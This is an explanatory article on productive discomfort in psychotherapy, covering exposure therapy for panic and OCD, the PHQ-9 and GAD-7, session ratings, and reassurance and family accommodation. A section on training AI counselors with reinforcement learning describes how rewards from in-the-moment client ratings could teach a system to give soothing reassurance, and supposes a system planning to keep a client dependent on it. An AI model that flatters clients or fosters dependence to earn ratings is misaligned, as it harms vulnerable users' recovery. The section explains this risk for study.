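# Productive Discomfort in Psychotherapy and the Limits of Client Session Ratings

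## What therapy asks of clients and how its effects are measured

Psychotherapy is the treatment of mental disorders and emotional problems through conversation and planned exercises with a trained therapist. Much of what therapists do, such as listening closely and explaining symptoms, brings some relief the same day. Other parts of treatment cause distress first, as when a client with a phobia approaches the thing she fears, or a client who relies on his family's reassurance goes without it. Therapists, researchers and, more recently, developers of AI counselors ask clients for ratings to find out whether treatment is working. Clients may rate that day's session or their symptoms over the past weeks, and the two kinds of ratings do not always match.

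An invented client, Ruth, shows how a client's rating of a therapist's reply can differ from its therapeutic benefit. Ruth is 34 and has panic attacks. When her heart races she fears a heart attack, so she has given up stairs, coffee and running for buses, although her doctor has examined her and found nothing wrong. During her fourth session, her pulse quickens and she asks the therapist whether it could be her heart. If the therapist tells her it certainly isn't, her fear drops within seconds. If the therapist reminds her that they had agreed to leave that question open for now, her fear climbs, and she would rate that reply poorly.

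Then Ruth and her therapist walk up and down the stairwell until her heart pounds, and they wait there while Ruth neither sits down nor takes her pulse. She goes home tired and rather cross. If asked that evening, she would probably rate the session below last week's, which they spent talking about her mother.

Three months later Ruth takes the stairs without thinking about it and has not had an attack for five weeks. With a therapist who answered her question every time, she might have rated every session warmly and still be waiting for elevators. But she might also have quit after the stairwell, or climbed stairs for weeks and gained nothing, so how pleasant a session is does not prove whether the treatment is good or bad. The example supports only the claim that how Ruth feels about a reply, how she feels about a session and how she is doing in three months are separate facts, and that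 a measurement of one may not track the others.

### Productive discomfort

Productive discomfort is distress that a client has agreed to, that the treatment's mechanism calls for, and that is expected to bring later benefit. Ruth's stairwell exercise meets all three conditions. The therapist explained it beforehand, and Ruth could have refused. The exercise has to make her heart pound so that she can learn that the pounding settles by itself. Both of them expect her to be freer afterwards. If the therapist had started the exercise without warning, her distress would not count as productive discomfort, even if she got better, because she would not have agreed to it.

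Much of the distress around a treatment does not help the client improve. Ruth is embarrassed in the waiting room and starts dreading her Thursday session on Tuesday. These are side effects, and a good therapist tries to reduce them because the treatment would work as well without them. Sparing Ruth the racing heart, however, would remove the treatment itself. Lasting harm means that the client ends up worse than she would otherwise have been, and stays worse. If Ruth left the stairwell convinced that she had barely survived, and was still avoiding the street six months later, that would be harm even though she had consented beforehand.

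The definition is difficult to apply because it includes a prediction that the client will benefit. A supervisor could establish on the day whether Ruth agreed to the exercise and whether it fits the treatment, but not whether it will help her. In week four, a client who will recover and one who will be harmed may feel equally bad, so it matters a great deal what therapists measure and when.

### Symptom questionnaires

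An outcome measure is a questionnaire or interview that scores a client's symptoms or functioning rather than the session. One of two short measures that recur throughout this subject is the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire. In *The PHQ-9*, Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams (2001) based its nine items on the nine diagnostic criteria in DSM-IV, the American psychiatric manual then in force. The items cover loss of interest, low mood, sleep, energy, appetite, self-blame, concentration, slowed or restless movement, and thoughts of death or self-harm. Clients mark how often each has been a problem over the last two weeks: not at all (0), several days (1), more than half the days (2) or nearly every day (3). The total runs from 0 to 27, and higher scores are worse.

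PHQ-9 scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20 are the lower cutoffs for mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe depression. Kroenke and colleagues chose them partly because clinicians can remember them easily. A score of 10 is the usual threshold for probable major depression, but a score alone is not a diagnosis. A diagnosis requires at least five of the symptoms to have been present on more than half the days, including low mood or loss of interest. Thoughts of death or self-harm count if present at all. A clinician must also rule out physical causes, normal bereavement and a history of mania.

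The GAD-7 is a similar questionnaire for anxiety. In *A Brief Measure for Assessing Generalized Anxiety Disorder*, Spitzer, Kroenke and colleagues (2006) chose the seven of thirteen candidate items that correlated most strongly with the total score. The items cover nervousness, uncontrollable worry, worry about too many things, trouble relaxing, restlessness, irritability and a fear that something awful might happen. As with the PHQ-9, respondents rate each item from 0 to 3 for the past two weeks, so totals range from 0 to 21. The thresholds for mild, moderate and severe anxiety are 5, 10 and 15.

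The right cut-off for a probable disorder depends on what is being screened for. A lower cut-off identifies more of the people who are ill but also produces more false positives. Spitzer and colleagues recommended a GAD-7 cut-off of 10 for generalized anxiety disorder, a condition of persistent and wide-ranging worry. *Depression, anxiety and their comorbidity in the Swedish general population* uses 8 because it is better for detecting any anxiety disorder. NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies for anxiety and depression Manual* (2018) also sets the threshold for a clinical case at 8 on the GAD-7, with a threshold of 10 on the PHQ-9, and bases its rules for recovery on these scores.

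These scores are much less closely tied to a particular session than a session rating is. Each one covers a fortnight, so Ruth's twenty bad minutes in a stairwell may hardly affect it. NHS England also advises services to collect the answers before a session starts, so the first score that could reflect any effect of the stairwell comes a week later.

More seriously, none of the GAD-7's seven items mentions panic attacks, Ruth's main complaint, or the obsessions and compulsions of obsessive-compulsive disorder. For such conditions, NHS England recommends an additional questionnaire specific to the disorder. Even then, a better score can mislead. The manual gives the example of a client with post-traumatic stress disorder who reports fewer intrusive memories. The therapist has to check whether the memories have faded or the client has become better at avoiding reminders. Ruth could similarly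 lower her anxiety score for a while by never hurrying anywhere.

Both teams designed their questionnaires to detect illness and grade its severity at a single point in time. Neither paper established how accurately the scores would track a person's progress through treatment, and Spitzer and colleagues thought that asking about a period shorter than two weeks might suit treatment trials better. Tracking progress is now one of the questionnaires' main uses, and the English services give both at every session.

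### Session ratings and the alliance

A session rating is a client's score, given at or just after a session, of how the session or the relationship with the therapist went. Several instruments collect such ratings. Masaryk University's *Session Reactions Scale-3*, for example, is meant to be completed right after the session or later the same day. The most frequently mentioned is the Session Rating Scale. The version in Miller and Duncan's *Visit (Session) Rating Scale* (2000) has four statements: that the client felt heard, understood and respected; that the session dealt with what she wanted to deal with; that the clinician's approach suits her; and that the visit was right for her overall. According to CORC's *Session Rating Scale (SRS)*, a guide for services, the client marks a ten-centimeter line for each statement, and the therapist adds up the centimeters, to a maximum of 40. Higher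 scores are better, whereas lower scores are better on the symptom questionnaires. A total below 36, or any single line below 9, is a reason to invite the client to comment.

Nothing on that form refers to distress, so a client could mark all four lines at the top after an hour of crying. Other forms include comfort in the score. On Northern Arizona University's *Session Rating Form* (2012), a client who found the session smooth and felt comfortable circles a 4, and one who found it rough and felt uncomfortable circles a 0, so the stairwell would lower Ruth's therapist's score by design. The same form has a separate item for depth, meaning whether the session got to the heart of things. *Evaluation and description in measures of psychotherapy session impact on clients*, by Stiles, Reynolds and colleagues, also uses a questionnaire that treats depth and smoothness as independent indexes. Ruth's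 fourth session was probably rough and deep, and adding the two scores together would obscure that.

Most of these forms draw on the idea of the therapeutic alliance, which is the bond between client and therapist together with their agreement on goals and tasks. The American psychologist Bordin (1979) proposed this three-part version in *The Generalizability of the Psychoanalytic Concept of the Working Alliance*, adapting an idea from psychoanalysis to fit any therapy. Goals are what the two are trying to change, which may be a person's lifelong ways of thinking and feeling in psychoanalysis or one specific habit in behavior therapy. Tasks are what each of them does to bring about that change. A patient in psychoanalysis says whatever comes to mind, while a patient in behavior therapy may keep a daily count of the times she stood up for herself. The bond is the trust and attachment that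 the work needs. Bordin thought different therapies involved different kinds of bond, since giving a patient a form to fill in creates a different bond from telling her how she comes across.

A client can endorse a task that she hates doing, so the alliance is not a measure of comfort. Horvath and Marx write that in a working relationship, both parties must see the tasks as relevant and effective, and both must accept responsibility for carrying them out. According to Bordin, a task's usefulness depends on how vividly the therapist can connect it to the client's own sense of what is wrong. Making that connection is the therapist's part in gaining consent to productive discomfort. Ruth, for example, climbs the stairs because she understands what they have to do with her panic.

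In a footnote, Bordin remarks that prison staff and inmates, who are supposedly working toward reform, typically settle on an alliance to get through their time together with as little upset as possible. A therapist and client can reach the same kind of agreement, and their session ratings might be excellent.

### Terms for reading the evidence

In a randomized trial, researchers assign clients to treatments at random, so the groups initially differ only by chance. A large enough difference at the end is therefore evidence of a treatment effect. An effect size expresses that difference in a common unit. Cohen's *d* is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. Hedges' *g* adds a small correction for small samples. If one group averages 7 on the GAD-7 at the end and another averages 10, and the standard deviation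 is 6, *d* is 0.5. By convention, 0.5 is a moderate effect and 0.8 is a large one.

A correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two quantities move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Its square is the share of the variance, or spread, in one quantity that a straight-line relation with the other accounts for. A correlation of 0.3, for example, corresponds to 9 percent of the variance. Neither figure shows whether either quantity causes the other or something else drives both.

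### How an AI system learns from ratings

Developers who train an AI counselor with reinforcement learning turn this kind of feedback into a reward, a number that scores what happened. Training adjusts the system's policy, which determines how likely each possible next reply is given the conversation so far, to favor replies that lead to more reward. A turn-level reward scores a single reply, and a session-level reward scores a whole conversation. A delayed reward, such as a GAD-7 score, arrives weeks or months after the replies it is meant to evaluate.

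How often the reward comes is one design choice. How far ahead the system learns to look is another, and people easily confuse the two. The horizon is the number of future steps whose rewards count when training evaluates a reply. Within the horizon, a discount factor between 0 and 1, written γ (gamma), sets how much later rewards weigh. Training credits a reply with

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the reply itself and r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards for the replies that follow. At γ = 1 every later reward counts in full. At γ = 0 only r₀ remains, and that is myopic training: each action is judged only by its immediate reward, so later effects give no incentive.

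Suppose Ruth is talking to a chatbot and scores each of four replies from 0 to 10. A policy that reassures her gets 8, 6, 5 and 5, with the scores falling because her question keeps coming back. A policy that helps her leave the question open gets 4, 7, 8 and 8. Myopic training counts only the score for the current reply, so at the first reply it favors reassurance, 8 to 4. With a discount factor of γ = 1, training counts all four scores equally and favors leaving the question open, 27 to 24. The two policies tie at a γ of about 0.78. The reward arrives at every turn in all these cases, so a turn-level reward alone does not make training myopic.

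The opposite confusion is also possible. A developer could replace the four scores with one rating at the end of the conversation and let every reply share the credit for it. This rating would cover more than a single reply, but if the horizon ends with the conversation, it would still leave out Ruth's next three months.

With a horizon that long, how much a distant reward is discounted depends on what counts as a step. If each reply is a step, twelve sessions of forty replies make 480 steps, and with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward 480 steps away keeps less than 1 percent of its weight. If the developer counts each session as a step instead, a reward twelve steps away keeps 89 percent.

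Myopic training also does not determine what the immediate reward measures. An experienced clinician could score each reply by how much she expects it to help Ruth by spring. A system with γ = 0 would then learn from the clinician's foresight without any incentive to plan ahead itself, whether toward Ruth's recovery or toward keeping Ruth dependent on the chatbot. If Ruth instead scores the replies while her heart is racing, the system learns what calms her in that moment.

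## Exposure therapy for anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder

Exposure is planned, repeated contact with a feared situation, thought or memory, without the usual escape or ritual. According to *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy*, exposure is the oldest part of cognitive behavioral therapy, a family of treatments that work directly on a client's thoughts and habits. A client can face the feared thing itself, imagine it, encounter it in virtual reality, or deliberately bring on a feared bodily sensation, as Ruth does when she climbs stairs until her heart pounds.

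In obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), unwanted thoughts provoke fear and the person performs rituals to relieve it. Therapists therefore combine exposure with response prevention, in which the client refrains from the ritual. Jacoby and Abramowitz (2016), in *Inhibitory learning approaches to exposure therapy*, give the example of a driver who fears that she has hit a pedestrian without noticing. She practices driving through crowded streets and afterwards resists checking the roadside or the local news for an accident.

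Both halves of this treatment are unpleasant by design, so exposure is the clearest example of productive discomfort. Exposure therapists also often ask clients to rate their distress every few minutes, which provides unusually good data on the discomfort itself. Researchers can use these ratings to test whether clients who feel worse during a session, or whose distress eases sooner, have better outcomes.

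### One session, step by step

Tom, an invented client, believes he will catch herpes from the doorknobs of public restrooms, a fear that Jacoby and Abramowitz also use as an example. He opens these doors with his sleeve and scrubs his hands afterwards. He and his therapist have ranked the situations he avoids by how much they frighten him, which therapists call a fear hierarchy. For today's exercise, they have agreed that Tom will touch the doorknob of the restroom down the hall and not wash his hands until he gets home. When the therapist asks what he expects to happen, Tom says he will get so anxious that he will have to run to the sink within ten minutes.

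At each step the therapist asks the client to rate his distress on the Subjective Units of Distress scale, from 0 (none) to 100 (the most he can imagine). The ratings here are made up, but they follow a common course.

| Minute | What Tom does | Distress |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Goes over the plan in the office | 20 |
| 5 | Stands in front of the restroom door | 45 |
| 10 | Touches the doorknob with a fingertip | 70 |
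| 15 | Grips it with his whole hand | 85 |
| 20 | Wipes that hand over his shirt and cheek | 90 |
| 30 | Waits in the hall with unwashed hands | 80 |
| 40 | Grips the doorknob again | 70 |
| 50 | Sits in the office, hands still unwashed | 55 |

Around minute 25, Tom asks whether the cleaners have been in that morning. The therapist does not answer, because an answer would relieve his doubt much as washing would. If Tom had washed at minute 20, his distress might have dropped to 25 almost at once, and the exercise would have failed.

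Tom's numbers measure only one aspect of his fear, and they are not session ratings. Jacoby and Abramowitz follow an older scheme that identifies fear by what people report, what they do (such as fleeing or washing) and bodily signs such as heart rate and sweating. These often don't match, which complicates much of the research on what happens in a session.

### How much exposure helps

Exposure with response prevention is the most effective psychological treatment for OCD, according to Jacoby and Abramowitz. They cite a 2012 meta-analysis that found a large improvement from before to after treatment (Hedges' *g* = 1.39). Randomized trials have also found the treatment more effective than relaxation, anxiety management and placebo pills. However, between 14 and 31 percent of patients do not respond, and up to 50 or 60 percent of those who do respond later relapse at least partly. Fewer than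 a fifth of the studies in the meta-analysis reported any follow-up, so the large effect mostly reflects how patients were doing soon after treatment. According to the protocol of a Swedish trial, *Four-day Intensive Treatment Versus Standard Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Adults* (2022), around half of patients still have symptoms after standard treatment.

Therapists in Bergen, Norway, developed a newer format that delivers exposure therapy over four consecutive days. Psychiatric News' *Exposure Therapy Outperformed Online CBT for OCD* (2026) describes its approach as "leaning into anxiety". Launes (2019) reported the first randomized trial of the method, in 48 patients, and noted that earlier studies had found reliable improvement in about 90 percent of patients after treatment and long-term recovery in nearly 70 percent.

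A larger trial at Hamburg's university hospital, published in *JAMA Network Open* in October 2026, produced more modest figures. Știrile ProTV's *O nouă metodă de tratament pentru tulburarea obsesiv-compulsivă a arătat rezultate promițătoare* reports that the researchers randomly assigned 60 adults with OCD to the four-day treatment and 59 to an eight-week online course without a therapist. After two preparatory sessions, patients in the four-day group spent the first day on explanation and planning, the next two on exposure with a therapist at their side, and the last on preventing relapse and planning practice at home.

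Three months later, 42.1 percent of the four-day group were in remission, against 13.6 percent of the online group. Remission meant a score of 12 or less on the Yale-Brown scale, the standard measure of OCD severity, which runs from 0 to 40. Symptoms had fallen by at least 35 percent in 61.4 percent of the four-day group and 25 percent of the online group, and the groups' scores differed by about 5.6 points on average. These differences are considerable, but the four-day group had a therapist for every patient and the online group had none. The trial is good evidence that two days of supervised exposure can reduce symptoms substantially, but it can't separate the effect of the exposure from the effect of having someone there to make sure it happens.

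### Two explanations of why it works

Edna Foa and Michael Kozak set out emotional processing theory in 1986, and for a long time it was the main explanation of how exposure works. They proposed that people store a fear in memory as a "fear structure", a set of linked ideas about a stimulus, a response and what they mean. For Tom these would be doorknobs, a racing heart with an urge to wash, and the thought "this will infect me". Touching the doorknob activates the structure, and his fear is the sign of this. He then has to take in information that does not fit the structure. His fear subsides although his hands are still dirty, which weakens the link between doorknobs and fear. After several sessions the meaning changes too, and infection seems less likely and less dreadful.

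Foa and Kozak's theory gives researchers three quantities to measure, all of which Tom's ratings supply:

- Initial fear activation is peak distress minus distress at the start: 90 − 20 = 70.
- Within-session habituation is peak distress minus distress at the end: 90 − 55 = 35.
- Between-session habituation is the peak in one session minus the peak in the next. If Tom reaches 75 next week, it is 90 − 75 = 15.

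If the theory is right, clients who score higher on these measures should improve more, and distress has to fall within sessions before it can fall between them. Therapists who follow the theory tell clients that their anxiety will come down, keep an exercise going until it does, and start with situations that are only moderately frightening.

Craske, Kircanski and colleagues (2008), in *Optimizing inhibitory learning during exposure therapy*, challenged this view with evidence from laboratory studies of extinction, in which a signal that used to precede something bad keeps appearing and nothing bad follows. Those studies indicate that the old association survives. On this account, now known as inhibitory learning theory, Tom will always have some memory that doorknobs mean herpes. Exposure gives him a competing memory of encountering doorknobs without anything bad happening. The new memory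 may prevail in the clinic hallway but not in a train station four months later, which would explain why so many patients relapse.

Tom forms the new memory because what he expected did not happen. His anxiety at minute 50 matters much less. Craske and colleagues drew on memory research, which found that how well people perform during practice poorly predicts how much they retain. People can even retain more from practice that feels harder, so Jacoby and Abramowitz write about building "desirable difficulties" into exposure.

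Suppose a fire alarm had ended Tom's session at minute 20, with his distress at 90. Under emotional processing theory, this would be a bad time to stop because his fear has had no chance to fall, and he may leave more convinced that it is justified. Under inhibitory learning theory, the session could still have helped, because he had predicted that he would be at the sink within ten minutes of first touching the doorknob, and ten minutes had passed without his going there.

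This example works only because Tom made a prediction that a short session could test. Nobody can show him in fifty minutes that he has not caught herpes. In *Great expectations*, a Leiden University dissertation on post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), Kooistra (2026) found that the lack of a testable prediction was a practical obstacle. Some patients fear "going crazy" or bodily damage many years away, and others cannot name anything they fear except that the exposure will be awful.

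The theories lead to different instructions for therapists. *Positive and negative affect influence learning during exposure therapy* uses data from a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, which randomly assigned people with social anxiety disorder or panic disorder to exposure based on one theory or the other. According to the trial's registry entry, as Syfrah reproduces it, therapists in the habituation group had clients work up a hierarchy of feared situations, stay in each situation until their fear declined, and repeat it until the fear was low. Therapists in the inhibitory learning group combined several feared things, varied the places and tasks, had clients recall earlier learning, and occasionally let the feared event happen. For example, a client with social anxiety might give a talk to friendly strangers one week and be openly snubbed the next.

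### Does distress in a session predict improvement?

There is little evidence that clients who are more frightened at the start of exposure do better, as they would if exposure needed to activate fear to work. Craske and colleagues found four studies in which a higher heart rate early in treatment went with more improvement, but the link did not hold for sweating, which is a better measure of fear, or for the distress clients reported. In a study of OCD by Foa herself and others, patients who reported more fear at the first exposure improved less by the end of treatment, and their initial fear was unrelated to improvement at follow-up.

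*Emotional Processing Theory Put to Test* (Rupp, Doebler and colleagues, 2016) pooled 21 studies of exposure therapy. Initial fear activation, measured in 17 of them (490 participants), had no reliable association with outcome. But clients who showed more habituation, meaning their distress fell more within or between sessions, tended to improve more.

The evidence for the habituation findings is weaker than it appears, though. Only five studies, with 116 participants, had measured the fall within sessions. Eight studies, with 304 participants, had measured it between sessions, but Rupp and colleagues found signs of selective reporting in those results and in the results for activation. Selective reporting means publishing mainly the measures that worked. For example, a study might record heart rate, sweating and reported distress, but give a correlation only for the one that reached significance.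 An average of such correlations will be biased, usually upward.

A correlation between habituation and recovery fits both theories. Distress may fall because the client has learned that the doorknob is safe, in which case the fall is a result of learning and may not itself contribute to recovery. Researchers can only find out whether it does by deliberately changing how much distress falls.

Craske and colleagues describe several experiments on whether people do better when their fear falls further during exposure. Rachman, Robinson and Lopatka (1987) stopped some participants when their fear had halved and kept others going until it was gone. Four weeks later, fear had returned more in those who continued until it was gone. This may be partly because fear that has dropped to zero has more room to rise. In a careful but apparently unpublished experiment by Farchione (2002), people afraid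 of spiders had three-minute exposures until they rated their fear at 10 or less, which took about four rounds. Half of them then did twice as many rounds again. Three weeks later, the two groups did equally well with a different spider. In a study of people afraid of heights, an hour of exposure in random order kept heart rates elevated throughout but worked as well as an hour in which they fell.

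These experiments are strong evidence against the idea that a client must calm down before an exposure ends. But most of them involved a single session and one specific fear, and Craske and colleagues acknowledge that repeated sessions might give different results. The best evidence on repeated sessions comes from patients with a far more serious condition.

### The Leiden studies

Hoeboer (2022), in *Choosing the right track*, analyzed the treatment of 86 adults with PTSD after childhood physical or sexual abuse. They received prolonged exposure, in which patients repeatedly recount their worst memories aloud and in detail, and also approach reminders of the trauma. Sessions lasted 90 minutes. Forty-four patients had up to 16 weekly sessions, and the other 42 had up to 14 sessions, most of them within four weeks. Every ten minutes during the recounting, patients rated their distress from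 0 to 100. Their average score on a 20-item PTSD questionnaire, scored from 0 to 80, fell from about 54 at the first session to about 31 at the fourteenth, among those still attending.

Most earlier studies had compared patients with one another. Hoeboer looked for a within-patient effect, a link between changes in one person over time. To show why this matters, Hoeboer notes that patients who have more sessions may do worse on average because those who recover quickly stop early, even if extra sessions don't make anyone worse. Similarly, some patients may calm down more during exposure and also recover faster because they learn quickly, even if calming down doesn't cause the faster recovery.

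Hoeboer found that when a patient's distress fell further than usual within a session, the patient had fewer symptoms at the next one (b = −0.04, p = 0.03). There was no sign that having fewer symptoms led to a larger fall in distress. Changes in peak distress from one session to the next, which nearly all previous studies had linked to recovery, did not predict the following session's symptoms (p = 0.86). They were related to recovery only when Hoeboer averaged them over the whole treatment and compared patients. Hoeboer suggests that a falling peak may simply be another sign that a patient is getting better.

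This finding is the best support for emotional processing theory, and it counts against the claim that the fall in distress within a session is irrelevant. Hoeboer's team registered the analysis plan in advance, and the only earlier study of this kind with within-patient data had a similar result. But the effect is small in practice, although Hoeboer reports it as moderate (*d* = 0.48). With a coefficient of −0.04, a fall in distress 25 points larger than usual goes with a symptom score one point lower on an 80-point scale. Such differences could add up over fourteen sessions, but a therapist could learn little from one session's ratings about whether that session had helped. Hoeboer also points out that when one change comes before another, this does not prove that the first caused the second.

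Kooistra used the same 86 patients to test a suggestion by some supporters of inhibitory learning that distress should rise and fall during a session. They reasoned that each new peak gives the client another chance to see that the feared outcome does not follow, and that the new memory becomes linked to many different states of mind. Kooistra measured variability as the standard deviation of a session's distress ratings. After a session with more variable distress, patients did not have significantly fewer symptoms at the next one (p = 0.345). Patients whose distress varied more on average did improve more, so variability may be a sign of who responds well to exposure without causing the response.

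Plots of the ratings showed that the standard deviation could be high even without ups and downs, as in a session where distress climbed steadily from 20 to 90 and stayed there. Kooistra tried two alternative formulas, but they also failed to predict the next session's symptoms. Variability overlaps with reduction too, since a large fall in distress also counts as variation. Even so, in about 9 percent of the 933 sessions with ratings, distress varied a good deal but had hardly fallen from its peak by the end.

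Both analyses include only patients who completed at least two sessions with the necessary measurements, so they exclude anyone who found the start of treatment unbearable and dropped out.

### Peaks, starting points and people who leave

The relationship between distress and outcome can also depend on when researchers measure distress. *What happens in session does not stay in session* (2011) examined group treatment for people with various anxiety disorders. Clients whose fear rose less and then fell less during the first exposure were more likely to drop out later. Across exposures, clients whose fear peaked at a lower level tended to have better results. To a lesser extent, clients whose fear rose more and fell more also tended to do better.

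Activation is the rise in a client's fear from the start of an exercise to its peak, so one client can have a lower peak than another but more activation. A client who goes from 10 to 60 has an activation of 50 points, while one who goes from 60 to 80 has an activation of 20. The first client came in calm, and the exercise frightened her. The second was already frightened when it began, perhaps by the waiting room or by something that week. A supervisor who saw only the peaks would think the second client had the more powerful session.

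A small rise in distress during the first session can have more than one explanation. The task may have been too easy to cause the client much fear. She may also have been looking away, silently repeating a prayer or planning her exit, which would explain why she did not come back. The distress rating is the same in each case, so the therapist has to ask her or watch what she does to find out which happened.

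### Is one way of doing exposure better?

Trials have mostly found little difference between traditional exposure and the inhibitory learning approach, in which therapists concentrate on what clients expect rather than on their distress. *Traditional Exposure Therapy Versus the Inhibitory Learning Approach* (Nadel, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,328 people with OCD who had received one or the other and found no significant difference in the numbers who responded (p = 0.138). The sample is very large, but the abstract of this conference poster mentions no random assignment, and the absence of a significant difference does not prove that the two approaches are equally effective.

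Kooistra also reviewed nine experiments, each with 40 to 249 participants, in which researchers had adjusted exposure to strengthen inhibitory learning. Kooistra concludes that none showed better symptom reduction, though two had partly favorable findings. In one of those, people with a spider phobia had less return of fear after practicing with several different spiders. However, in an experiment with 50 young people with specific phobias, those who advanced in small steps improved more than those who advanced in large steps, even though the large steps contradicted expectations more strongly, as the theory recommends.

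In Kooistra's own experiments with PTSD patients, inhibitory learning had no advantage either. In one, therapists identified what patients feared would happen and stressed that it had not. After a single session, these patients were no better off than patients who had exposure without that emphasis. In a second, a full course based on inhibitory learning reduced symptoms, but so did a course based on emotional processing.

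This evidence is not conclusive. Most of the nine experiments recruited volunteers with a particular fear who were not seeking treatment, and none tested clients seeking help for panic or social anxiety, as the Los Angeles trial did. The theories are also hard to tell apart in practice. If Tom believes that his fear will never subside, its fall from 90 to 55 is habituation, but it also contradicts what he expected. Kooistra also notes that exposure already works so well that any improvement would be small and hard to detect.

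Changes in expectation accompany recovery in several studies of OCD and anxiety disorders. But therapists have not yet reliably produced more recovery by targeting expectations directly. Kooistra recommends keeping both sets of techniques and is more worried that many patients never receive exposure.

### Using the distress rating

Therapists cannot tell from a distress rating why distress changed. In an experiment described by Craske and colleagues, Sloan and Telch (2002) had people with claustrophobia spend 30 minutes in a confined space. Some could use safety behaviors, small precautions that make a feared situation feel less dangerous. Their distress started at about the same level as the other groups' and fell about as much during the exposure, but they did worse at follow-up.

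Rewarding low distress would therefore be a mistake. The quickest way to bring Tom's distress from 90 to 25 is to let him wash, and a therapist judged on how calm her clients are would soon find reasons to allow it. Even rewarding distress that falls by itself is risky. Jacoby and Abramowitz warn that when therapists stress the fall, clients may conclude that anxiety is bad in itself and see the next ordinary surge as a failure.

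Rewarding high distress would be no better. Fear activation is not reliably linked to recovery, and lower peaks went with better results in the group study. A therapist who earned credit for every distress rating of 90 would also have reason to choose the most frightening task on the list, whether or not Tom needed it. Distress should be neither rewarded nor punished, because its level in a session does not reliably predict later gain. Hoeboer's result does not change this, because one point of improvement for a 25-point fall in distress is too weak a link to judge a session by.

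Therapists still have good reasons to ask for a distress rating. A 15 at the restroom door may mean the task is too easy, and a sudden drop at minute 25 is a reason to ask Tom whether he just wiped his hand on his sleeve.

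## Reassurance and family accommodation

When Tom asked during his exposure session whether the cleaners had been in, his therapist did not answer. At home he asks his wife, Claire, and she answers. Reassurance seeking is the clinical term for repeatedly asking other people for information about a feared threat. It is common in OCD and anxiety disorders, and the people who answer are mostly relatives and friends acting out of kindness.

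### How the loop works

One evening Tom notices a small cut on his thumb and remembers touching a doorknob at work. His distress rises to 70. He asks Claire whether anyone can catch herpes from a doorknob, she says of course not, and his distress drops to 25. An hour later he realizes she didn't know about the cut, so her answer no longer seems to cover his case. He asks again and shows her the thumb. This time the relief lasts twenty minutes before he starts to wonder whether she really looked or only wanted to get back to her book.

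A person has a doubt, asks for reassurance, and feels relieved by the answer. Then the doubt returns, and they ask again sooner or ask for more. Tom's distrust of Claire's answer is typical. According to *A theoretical review of interpersonal emotion regulation in eating disorders*, many people doubt the quality or sincerity of the reassurance they get and ask for more, which strains the relationship and makes later answers worse. Claire's fifth "no" is shorter and crosser than her first, which gives Tom another reason to doubt it.

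The review attributes the repetition to negative reinforcement, in which a behavior becomes more likely because it removes something unpleasant. "Negative" refers to the removal, not to punishment. Asking for reassurance removes Tom's fear within seconds nearly every time, while any harm comes much later.

Answering also rewards Claire because it stops questions she finds unpleasant. If she refuses nine times and gives in at the tenth, she ends a miserable quarter of an hour, and Tom learns that asking ten times works.

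Negative reinforcement explains why Tom keeps asking, but not why he stays afraid of doorknobs. *The role of reassurance seeking in obsessive compulsive disorder* addresses the fear by comparing reassurance to washing and checking, which also prevent a person from finding out that the feared outcome would not have happened without them. Reassurance also passes some of the responsibility to whoever gives it, so if Tom does fall ill, Claire is partly responsible because she told him not to worry. In *Dynamics of Reassurance-Seeking in Human–LLM Interaction*, a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, Wang (2026) adds that the person never learns that he already knew enough to judge for himself.

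Patients' own accounts fit this explanation. In *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?*, Halldórsson and Salkovskis (2017) found that patients with either condition sought reassurance when they took unwanted thoughts, doubts, anxious feelings or bodily sensations as signs of threat. The patients found the urge hard to resist, and seeking reassurance took up a lot of their time.

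But the accounts don't prove that reassurance keeps the disorder going. People with OCD who seek reassurance have more severe obsessions than those who don't, and *The role of reassurance seeking in obsessive compulsive disorder* interprets this as severe obsessions driving people to seek reassurance. Wang cites a study in which anxiety and reassurance seeking rose and fell together from day to day, but that doesn't show which came first either. The claustrophobia experiment, in which people who used safety behaviors did worse at follow-up, is closer to a causal test, though it didn't involve reassurance. The most direct test is to have the people who give reassurance stop.

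### What families do

Reassurance is one form of family accommodation, the changes relatives make to their own behavior to spare an anxious person distress. Hannah, an invented nine-year-old, is afraid that her parents will die when they are out of her sight. Her father lies beside her until she falls asleep, her mother texts her at every school break, and her parents have not gone out together in the evening for a year.

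Researchers usually measure accommodation by asking how often it happens. In *Moderators of response to child-based and parent-based child anxiety treatment*, Lebowitz, Zilcha-Mano and colleagues (2021) used the Family Accommodation Scale – Anxiety, which has parent and child versions. Collecting both is useful because parents and children tend to disagree about the child's anxiety. Hannah, for example, may think of her father lying beside her as a normal part of bedtime rather than a special arrangement.

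Accommodation of anxiety is very common in families of autistic children, according to Rozenblat, Shimshoni and colleagues (2023) in *A Pilot Trial of SPACE (Supportive Parenting for Anxious Childhood Emotions)*. Since nearly every parent sometimes lets a frightened child avoid something, how often a family accommodates is more informative than whether it does. In the researchers' summary, accommodation in anxious children generally is associated with less distress in the short term, but also with more severe symptoms, more trouble with daily life, poorer results from treatment and a heavier burden on parents.

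These correlations do not show what causes what. Hannah's parents may be preventing her from learning that she can fall asleep alone by lying beside her every night, or they may lie beside her because she is already so frightened. An anxious father might also pass on a tendency to worry and find it hard to leave the room. The link with poorer treatment results could arise because the most severely ill children get the most accommodation and are also the hardest to treat.

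A study that followed 151 inhibited preschoolers through two treatment programs found some evidence that the influence runs from child to parent. In one analysis, children's anxiety predicted later changes in parents rather than the reverse, though only in one program. Influence could also run in both directions at once, much as it does for Tom and Claire.

### Treating only the parents

The best evidence that accommodation matters comes from Supportive Parenting for Anxious Childhood Emotions (SPACE), a treatment in which the therapist never meets the child. *Efficacy of a parent-based treatment for children and adolescents with obsessive-compulsive disorder* describes a version with twelve weekly one-hour sessions. The therapist first discusses the child's problems with the parents and explains the approach. The parents then practice supportive responses, which acknowledge the child's fear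 and express confidence that she can cope with it. Next they list their accommodations, choose one to change, and make a detailed plan. They tell the child about the plan in a letter, carry it out despite her protests, and move on to another accommodation once they have reduced the first.

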